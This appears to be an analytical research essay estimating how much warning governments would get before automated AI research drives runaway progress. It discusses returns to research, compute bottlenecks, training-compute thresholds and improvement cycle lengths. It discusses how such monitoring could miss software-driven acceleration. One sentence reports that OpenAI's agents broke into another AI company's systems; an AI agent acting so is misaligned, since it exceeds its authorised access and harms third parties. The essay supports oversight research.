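Lowering ε from 0.39 to 0.1 adds 19 months to the window, while raising it to 1.0 removes only four. But the longest windows may never close. At ε = 0.1, the same chips would have to yield ten billion times as much AI capability before progress reached 10x (last column). Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows where those limits are, but software could well reach them before improving ten-billion-fold.

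### Estimating r from papers and efficiency gains

Researchers estimate r by comparing two growth rates. If software efficiency doubles four times while the number of researchers doubles three times, r is 4/3. The reasoning is that when both grow steadily, the extra researchers must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the ratio of the growth rates measures the strength of one effect relative to the other.

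In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied this to computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months. As a stand-in for the number of researchers, they counted the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of this count gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the count doubled about every 13 months. A fuller statistical model that allows for random variation in progress gave a median r of 1.44.

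*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the same approach to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and reward). Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the central case takes its λ and β from the same paper. The 90% interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, starts just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, include it.

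| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 across the three 90% intervals | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
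| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI software, with hardware growing | none given | 1 to 4 (best guess) | Forethought |
| AI software, with hardware fixed | none given | 0.5 to 2 (best guess) | Forethought |

Even the language-model interval, the most favourable to acceleration, allows very different lengths of warning. With β at 1.01, the time between 2x and 10x is 38 months at the interval's lower end and about ten weeks at its upper end.

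The chess engine Stockfish has by far the best data. Volunteers test changes to it on a shared platform, so Erdil and colleagues had daily counts of tests and 255 measurements of the engine's strength. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. The quick method of dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, well above the threshold. But when they used the more careful method of fitting the full equation to the same data, r was about 0.83, which is below the threshold.

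Nobody has a series like that for AI research. Ho and Whitfill had a single average growth rate for each of their three fields, so they had to assume that software progress had been constant. They suspect this assumption may already be wrong, because progress may have accelerated with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

The same shortage of data also makes it hard to estimate the length of the window. That length depends on the difference between λ and β, but when researchers and efficiency both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β. Erdil and colleagues put β for computer vision anywhere from 0.22 to 4.05. Given that range, even if r were known to be exactly 1.4, T could still be anywhere from under seven months to more than six years.

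Ho and Whitfill also measured research inputs using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers since late 2022, rather than paper counts. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of the research budget. If staff get the remaining third, the combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew threefold, which makes r about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method leaves out work at universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also uses.

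### Why r may be lower or higher

All of these estimates for AI come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly. If more compute produced some of the gains, directly or by allowing more experiments, the estimates overstate how much progress researchers could make with a fixed stock of chips. Some gains also depend on large scale. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves efficiency greatly in large training runs but rather little in small ones. Forethought adds that each new scale of computing may have made new ideas easy to find, and that this would stop if the hardware stopped growing.

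How much this lowers r depends on whether additional researchers can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Under one simple assumption, Ho and Whitfill would divide all their estimates by three, which would put every central value below 1.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data. They leave out later training and the tools that companies build around a model, and Forethought thinks that including these could raise r by up to a factor of two. Using an efficiency gain to make a model more capable may also add more to the research workforce than using it to run extra copies. Forethought thinks that accounting for this could raise r by up to another factor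 of two.

Errors in counting researchers could make estimates of r too high or too low. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible for the progress. Ho and Whitfill think a wider count would probably raise the estimate of r, because staff and compute have grown more slowly in universities than in companies. With slower growth in inputs, the same gains in efficiency imply higher returns.

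Forethought considered most of these adjustments in reaching its guess of 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. I would not put much weight on the exact endpoints, since the factors of two are also guesses. At 0.5, progress fades away, while at 2 the window is less than four months.

Progress that is slowing could still be fast for a while. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first doubling of software efficiency to one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year, which is perhaps comparable to the yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined when Forethought wrote. Anyone watching for dangerous capabilities would have reason to worry even as progress slowed.

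### Why rising and fading progress look alike

Suppose two companies have fully automated their research, and ε is 0.1 at the first and −0.1 at the second. At both, software efficiency takes 4.5 months to double the first time. Each doubling multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.1 = 1.07 at the first company and by 2^−0.1 = 0.93 at the second, so the next doubling takes 4.2 and 4.8 months respectively. After a year, efficiency has grown 7.1-fold at the first company and 5.8-fold at the second.

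If nothing else changes, only the first company will ever reach a runaway pace. But the evidence after two doublings is a difference of about 19 days. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

Comparing successive doublings is easier than measuring one exactly, because if a method always overstates progress by the same proportion, the error cancels out. But progress is uneven. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. A jump like that could easily hide a 7% slowdown or be mistaken for the start of a lasting acceleration.

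METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9x with a range down to 1.3x, gives a rough idea of how long it might take to detect a speedup clearly. With the same proportional error, an evaluator could rule out a steady pace only once the central estimate reached about 1.46x. In the central case, that happens after 6 months, leaving 11 months before 10x. At ε = 0.1, it happens after 21 months, leaving 39 months.

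So waiting for a clear reading uses up the same share of the time in both cases, but it leaves many more months near the threshold. The number of months matters because institutions take months to measure, report and respond. In the first worked example, measuring and reporting take 4 months and responding takes 9. With those delays, a 2x alarm leaves a usable window of 14 months at ε = 0.1, but in the central case the action comes more than five months too late.

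A slow acceleration therefore leaves more time to respond, provided it stays slow. Suppose ε is 0.1 until the pace reaches 2x, and governments plan for the 27 months that seem to remain before it reaches 10x. If better AI researchers then raise ε to 0.39, the pace reaches 10x in about 7 months instead. Earlier measurements might not have shown that this would happen.

### Measurements cover only part of the curve

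Ord shows that this problem would remain even with perfect measurements. Growth becomes infinite by some date only if the total time needed for all future gains is finite. The gains already measured took a finite time in either case, so the outcome depends entirely on the part of the curve that people haven't reached.

Measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. This is because accelerating progress can level off later, while slowing progress can speed up again and make up for the delay, as long as it never stops completely.

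In one of Ord's formulas, the rate of improvement (dA/dt) is proportional to A × log A, so growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite in a finite time. When the natural logarithm of A is 10, a 1% gain in A raises the rate of improvement by 1.1%, exactly as it does in the usual equation with ε = 0.1, so an evaluator measuring at that point would get the same result from both processes. If both start from there at the same pace, going from 2x to 10x that pace takes 27 months under the usual equation and about nine years under Ord's formula.

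The result applies less strictly to a warning window, because the window ends at 10x and only the curve between the present and 10x matters. But that part of the curve is still ahead when the alarm goes off, and it is very long when returns are near the threshold. At ε = 0.1, someone would have to extrapolate from a few doublings to 33, compared with 8.5 in the central case.

Ord counts a measured ε above zero as evidence for an explosion and one below zero as evidence against, though he calls such evidence limited. I think this evidence is much better when ε is well above zero, because the pace could then reach 10x before the curve could change much. With a measured ε of 0.1, we couldn't predict whether an explosion would happen or when.

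Repeated measurements of ε can help distinguish the usual equation from Ord's formula, which a single measurement can't. In the example above, by the time the pace has doubled, ε is still 0.1 under the usual equation but has halved to 0.05 under Ord's formula. He therefore recommends tracking how the strength of the feedback has been changing. He also wants AI companies to report their generation times, or how long each round of improvement takes. How quickly these times shrink, and how far they could shrink, is evidence about how the curve will continue.

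### A disagreement that new data may not settle

Experts also disagree about what lies ahead, which leads them to interpret the same evidence differently. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automating AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off well before that.

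Each group could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. At the time, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. The rising share of automated research tasks could likewise mean that AI was about to speed up the automation of everything else, or that companies were automating the tasks easiest to specify and check and would soon run out of them.

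Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the disagreement, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Ord describes the same problem mathematically. If no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or AI research may not have reached it yet. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases even if they knew the exact value of r for today's research.

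But an explanation that reconciles a view with current evidence usually implies a prediction. If models struggled with a mouse because their tools were poor, they should have improved quickly once developers fixed the tools. If AI is automating only the easy tasks, its share of the work should stop rising when no easy tasks are left. Before the results come in, people on both sides could write down such predictions, with dates, and say which results would change their minds. They might still disagree afterwards, but they would find it harder to explain those results away.

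Toner and colleagues still want companies and governments to collect more indicators, and some of their suggestions would help show which of the two views is right. One is to track how quickly AI moves from writing code to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to choosing research directions. Another is to record whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, people could remain essential even while AI takes over most of their old tasks, but if they don't, one of the main reasons to expect a slow acceleration becomes weaker.

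Better estimates of r would need data that companies mostly keep private. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments to further analysis of old records. They propose, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute to measure how much software progress people can make when compute is scarce.

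## How software-only and compute-bound acceleration differ in warning

How much warning people outside the AI companies could get depends partly on whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers. If better algorithms are enough, progress could speed up on chips the companies already own, and the first outward sign might be an unexpectedly good product. If research also needs more chips, someone has to order, manufacture and power them first, which takes months or years and is hard to hide.

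### Three loops and their delays

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, so the number of chips grows too.

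Each loop has a delay between the work AI does and the better AI that results. The delays, chances and room to grow in the table come from Forethought, and the last column is an inference from the delays.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow | First sign visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less to improve an existing one | 50% | Trillionfold | Possibly none before a product release |
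| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | Millionfold | Changes to production lines, then new chips |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth | Building sites, orders for machines and power |

These chances, which Forethought calls very rough, assume that each loop runs by itself after full automation, unimpeded by regulation or conflict. They rise to 75% for software and chip technology together and to 90% for all three loops. The chances are higher for hardware because doubling research on chips has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, and because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots.

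The software-only loop would give the least warning and is also the least likely to keep accelerating. But it would probably start first, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data they need on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice at other companies, and chip production would need much better robots.

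Chip factories take years to build before they make any chips. Suppose a runaway pace depended on factories that take three years to build, and institutions had the same 13 months of delays as in the first worked example. Someone who noticed the start of construction would have a usable window of 36 − 13 = 23 months, whereas in the central case the response to a 2x alarm comes too late.

More people would also see evidence of acceleration through chip technology than of a software-only explosion. Forethought expects a software-only explosion to begin most likely in the United States, among the few owners of AI chips and algorithms. Acceleration through chip technology would also involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so several governments would be able to observe it.

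The hardware loop also depends on money, which leaves financial records. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how chips earn revenue that pays for more chips. It says that computing power at the leading AI companies has recently grown 3 to 4 times a year, and revenue 4 to 5 times. If both began to grow faster, the change would appear in accounts and order books before the extra chips arrived. But a new factory or a large order is only weak evidence of acceleration, because AI chip production already doubles about every year. An observer would have to look for growth above that trend, and companies might be adding capacity to serve customers rather than to do research.

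Better algorithms leave no such trail. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't currently see what goes on inside AI labs. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that a chart Anthropic published on 4 December included three unreleased models from August, September and November. Outsiders therefore waited at least three months to see even a data point for the August model. In the central case, three months is about 40% of the time between 2x and 10x.

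### How far software alone might go

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the software loop for Forethought in August 2025. Their growth equation resembles the central case's, but research needs both labour and compute for experiments:

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β), with R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L is research labour, which grows in proportion to software (A). C is compute for experiments, which stays fixed, and k is a constant. With α at 0.5, four times as much labour on the same chips only doubles the research input R. The acceleration exponent becomes αλ − β. With all three parameters at their medians, it is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.39 in the central case, which leaves compute out.

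The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour immediately grows 900-fold. Three main parameters determine what happens next.

The first is the initial jump in the pace of software progress. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that such systems would speed up overall progress by 2x to 20x, with an average of 5x, which implies about 10x for software. When they estimated each source of the speedup separately, their answers implied 28x. The equation gives 15x. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, with a range of 2x to 32x, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of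 the easy improvements.

The second parameter is the returns to research effort (r), adjusted for fixed compute, with a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The third is how much software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden compare AI with the human brain. They suppose that training the first such system takes 10^28 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so software would have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match the brain. They then estimate how much better than the brain a system could learn, for example with more or better-chosen data and without biology's constraints. Their total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In the simulation, r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

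They ran the model many times, each time drawing the parameters at random from their ranges, along with a less important parameter for how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

| Progress from software alone | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent rate, half of which came from software. Making three years of progress in one year through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, or an average software pace of 6x. The median jump to 8x is enough, even if progress never accelerates further. Making ten years of progress in one year requires an average software pace of 20x, which takes an unusually large jump or a long acceleration afterwards.

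If every parameter takes its median value, progress accelerates only slightly. Each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the last, r drops below 1 after a little under two orders of magnitude, and the pace peaks at around 10x. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump, so any useful warning would have to come before full automation. Davidson and Houlden also modelled AI that improves gradually and speeds up research before full automation, and still found that three years' worth of progress in one year was likely and ten years' worth unlikely.

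The estimates assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make them safe or check the legal risks. This assumption suits a warning window, which should describe what happens if no one responds. The estimates also assume fixed compute, which probably makes them too low.

### The dispute over the ceiling

Readers objected most to the estimated ceiling. For example, Davidson and Houlden guessed that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might be worth a factor of 3 to 30. Critics asked why it couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the number. The upper guesses for all the factors multiply to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, but Davidson and Houlden lowered the total to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extremely high and some factors might overlap.

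Davidson agreed that these guesses were especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable. When he reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of fifteen years' progress in four months rose from roughly zero to about 10%. He still defended the original range, arguing that ten orders of magnitude is already a very large gain by the standards of machine learning and that r might well fall below 1 on the way there.

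The critics seem right that the range was too narrow, but a higher ceiling mainly means that progress runs further after the warning period ends. In the central case, the pace reaches 10x after a 370-fold improvement, which is under three orders of magnitude, while even the lowest ceiling is six orders of magnitude away. A higher ceiling also slows the fall in r, which could bring 10x somewhat sooner.

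### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The simulation also takes a middle position on a question that could matter more, which is how well researchers can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. At σ = 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, more researchers always help, but each increase helps less. Above 1, enough researchers can replace compute.

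The table shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers grows and the chips stay the same. It uses the standard formula for substitution between labour and compute, with equal weight on each at the start.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 8.3x | 16x |
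| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | no limit |

There is always a limit if σ is below 1, so Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion on fixed chips implausible in that case. It would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and then human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

But progress can reach a runaway pace without exploding in the mathematical sense. At σ = 0.8, research effort can rise 16-fold before compute stops the increase, so the pace could pass 10x if ideas didn't get much harder to find. At σ = 0.5, the pace could barely reach the threshold for a 2x alarm. On these assumptions, the value of σ that matters for the warning window is about 0.77, where the limit is 10x.

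To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of research compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the mix shifts by proportionally more than the relative price, σ is above 1.

In one version of the model, the input to research is raw compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. In the other, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

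Suppose a company acquires ten times as many chips, but its largest model now takes ten times as much computation to train. The company has ten times as much total compute for research, but it can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Better algorithms don't increase that number either, because they raise the effective compute for experiments and for the largest model by the same proportion.

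The same history supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether wages are compared with the price of computation or the price of a full-size experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could substitute one for the other. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If staff could have replaced those experiments, companies should have shifted spending towards staff. The share they spent on staff fell instead, which suggests that researchers need the experiments.

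Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. In the second version, this assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong". Taken literally, a fixed number of experiments and a σ of zero would mean that all the researchers hired over the decade added nothing.

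The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but this change moved σ from above 1 to below it. A σ of 0.89 would still leave plenty of room for a runaway pace, since the limit on research effort at that value is over 300x with equal weights.

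### Whether small experiments are enough

The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size gives the same answer, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full size. A fixed reduction in size raises the number of experiments only once, so to remove the bottleneck researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments, but they consider the question open.

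Algorithms that help mainly at large scale, such as the transformer, make this harder. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that gives a 2-fold gain in a training run of 10^15 operations and a 1,000-fold gain at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size might discard it.

Algorithms that give larger efficiency gains at larger scales also distort measurements of progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 size, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the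 gain depends on the larger training run and would not appear if the stock of chips were fixed.

Davidson thinks the actual distortion is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. That is plausible, but in his own example a gain of 2.5x (1.3 doublings) is measured as 3.3x (1.7 doublings). If yearly figures overstated progress by that much, correcting them would reduce r in the central case from 1.39 to about 1.06, close to the point where acceleration stops. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question, which is a modest request because they need only rerun their new algorithms at last year's size.

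### When software needs hardware

If compute strictly limits research, research effort can grow only as fast as compute, and software progress can't far outpace it. Sustaining software progress at ten times its previous pace would then require compute to grow ten times as fast as before. Compute has recently grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, which means doubling about every seven months, and ten times that rate would mean doubling about every three weeks. Chip factories take years to build, so they couldn't supply this soon, and any serious attempt would be obvious.

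If the limit is less strict, acceleration could fall between the software-only and compute-bound cases. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one sector help research in others. Better software can help design chips, for example, and better chips can run more software research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so.

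In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. If the pace followed the central case's formula, six years would allow 72 × (0.5 − 0.1) ≈ 29 months between 2x and 10x. This is only a rough comparison, since the simulation covers the whole economy and may not follow that formula. But 29 months would leave time for a response that took a year.

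80,000 Hours finds a similar split among forecasters. Those who expect algorithms to drive the acceleration usually predict an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who emphasise chips and robots predict a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

The software-only and compute-bound accounts could both turn out to be partly right. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a "limited" software explosion, a rapid burst of progress, slows after about a thousandfold improvement and that slower acceleration through hardware follows later. The central case reaches 10x after a 370-fold improvement, so the pace could become unmanageable during the burst, before factories showed anything unusual. A government that relied on hardware signs would miss this first acceleration, though it would be well prepared for the later one.

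### What training-compute thresholds can still warn of

Some rules for AI companies apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, often 10^26. This is convenient because a company knows the number before it finishes training. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that threshold were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

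*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says the figure includes the later stages of training and calls the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If dangerous models need fewer chips, a secret project could train one in a data centre too small for inspectors to watch. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, so the threshold may still catch the strongest systems, at least for now.

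Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about its own rules. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that because the rules relied on 10^26 alone, they did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems.

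Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a limited time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same ability takes 10^25 operations after 15 months. In the central case, that tenfold drop takes about 11 months from full automation. Lowering the threshold tenfold a second time would then offset only 4.6 more months of progress, and a third time less than two. By the time the pace reached 10x, the threshold would have to be below 3 × 10^23 operations to catch the same ability.

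A fixed compute threshold also can't detect acceleration. It can flag an unusually large training run, which is useful if progress depends on large runs. When progress comes from algorithms, companies can reach a given ability with smaller and smaller runs, so the number of new models above the threshold could fall even as progress speeds up.

Training compute would be a better leading indicator if companies published it together with a measure of capability. Observers could then track how much computation a given ability requires, and if that amount began falling faster, it would mean that software was improving faster. Kaplan's article discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies use it to set common limits. Kaplan considers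 loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. Loss doesn't capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so progress there could speed up without changing it.

Kaplan's figures also bear on the dispute over experiments, though they don't settle it. A company with 10^27 operations available for research can run ten full-size experiments if its largest model takes 10^26, but a hundred if it takes 10^25. Smaller training runs therefore weaken the compute objection. But the compute total for a finished model doesn't include the experiments that led to its algorithms, and Anthropic may have found those algorithms only because it had a lot of compute for testing them.

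How a company divides its chips among uses may be more informative than the size of any one training run. Anthropic has proposed making this division public. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an example company that uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable when it isn't restraining itself and 20% when it is. Moving from 20% to 66% would more than triple its research compute without any new chips, so people monitoring chip factories wouldn't see the change and it wouldn't trigger a training threshold. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the chip-hours that each job uses. They think basic logs would be too easy to cheat, but that additional checks could keep the error to about 6%, which is small compared with a shift from 20% to 66%.

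## How the length of one improvement cycle limits the pace

A company has to train, test and deploy a better model before anyone can do research with it. Ord calls the length of one such improvement cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time is three months, a discovery made in January can't speed up research in February. The formula behind the central case leaves out this delay and treats every software improvement as if it sped up research as soon as someone found it.

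Feedback in AI research comes in rounds, as it does between a microphone and a speaker. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. Those steps are too short to matter much, but in AI research a step can last for months, which affects how fast progress can accelerate and how many measurements anyone can take along the way.

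### When growth can reach infinity

Ord numbers the rounds and writes Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the capability it adds. He proves that A reaches infinity by some finite date if and only if

Σ Tₙ converges and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞

For A to pass every finite level before some fixed date, the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to more than any finite number. If only finitely many rounds fit in before the date, and each adds a finite amount, A is still finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds fit in but their gains have a finite total, A never passes that total. When both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the combined length of all the rounds has elapsed.

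Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other. If the rounds last 1 month, ½ month, ⅓ month, ¼ month and so on, their total length grows without limit, though very slowly, so A stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01 months, which is slightly shorter, the total is about 100 months, and A reaches infinity by then even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

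Shrinking doubling times don't prove that growth will become infinite at a finite date. Suppose a company's rounds always take three months, and software efficiency grows 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second and 16-fold in the third. The doubling time halves each round, from 3 months to 1.5 to 0.75. In Solomonoff's series, where each single doubling takes half as long as the one before, a first doubling of 3 months would lead to infinite growth at month six. The company's efficiency has grown only 8-fold by then, because its second round contains two doublings of 1.5 months each. Its third contains four of 0.75 months each. Since every round takes three months, the total time grows without limit as the rounds continue.

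A fixed generation time therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows a runaway pace. In the same example, the pace doubles with every round and passes 10x after a year.

### The central case in three-month rounds

In the central case, software efficiency (A) starts out growing at a rate of 0.135 a month, and that rate rises in proportion to A^0.39. Suppose the company can update the rate only once every three months, when it finishes a new model. During the first round, A grows by a factor of e^(3 × 0.135) = 1.5. The second round then runs 1.5^0.39 = 1.17 times as fast as the first, and so on.

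| Month | Pace with three-month rounds | Pace with continuous growth | Efficiency gain in the round that starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.6-fold |
| 6 | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.8-fold |
| 9 | 1.8x | 1.9x | 2.0-fold |
| 12 | 2.3x | 2.7x | 2.6-fold |
| 15 | 3.4x | 4.8x | 3.9-fold |
| 18 | 5.7x | 19x | 10-fold |
| 21 | 14x | infinite at month 19 | 290-fold |

With three-month rounds, the pace first exceeds 2x at month 12 and 10x at month 21, so the window lasts nine months instead of 7.6. With one-month rounds, the window also lasts nine months, from month 10 to month 19. But an observer sees nine rounds in that window if each takes one month, and only three if each takes three months. The last of those three rounds raises the pace from 5.7x to 14x.

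An observer who judges the pace by comparing finished models has even less evidence. Work at 2.3x begins in month 12, but its results appear only in the model finished in month 15. The results of work at 5.7x appear in month 21, just as the pace reaches 14x.

The example probably makes the late rounds too productive, because it holds the growth rate fixed within each round, although ideas get harder to find as soon as researchers have used up the easy ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) assumes that difficulty rises immediately, while help from better AI arrives after a delay. In this model, however fast research runs, the feedback can multiply its pace each cycle by at most the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which ideas get harder. In the central case, this limit is 1.40 ÷ 1.01 = 1.39, the same as r.

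Each cycle can multiply the pace by at most 1.39, so a fivefold increase from 2x to 10x takes at least 4.9 cycles. With three-month cycles, the window between 2x and 10x would be at least 15 months, about twice as long as under continuous growth. With the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes, it would be at least 30 months. Extra staff or chips would raise the pace without changing the limit per cycle, so only shorter cycles or stronger feedback could shorten the window.

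### Four phases

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and describes what would happen if they fell to some minimum instead. At first, capability grows exponentially at a rate that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards the minimum that machine speed allows, and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off near some ceiling.

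This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same proportion, which Ord finds plausible. The pace can then rise only if the rounds get shorter. If every round makes software 1.5 times as efficient, as the first one does in the table, three-month rounds must shrink to nine days for the pace to reach 10x. If they can't get shorter than a month, the pace stops rising at 3x. A 2x alarm would then go off correctly, but runaway progress would not follow.

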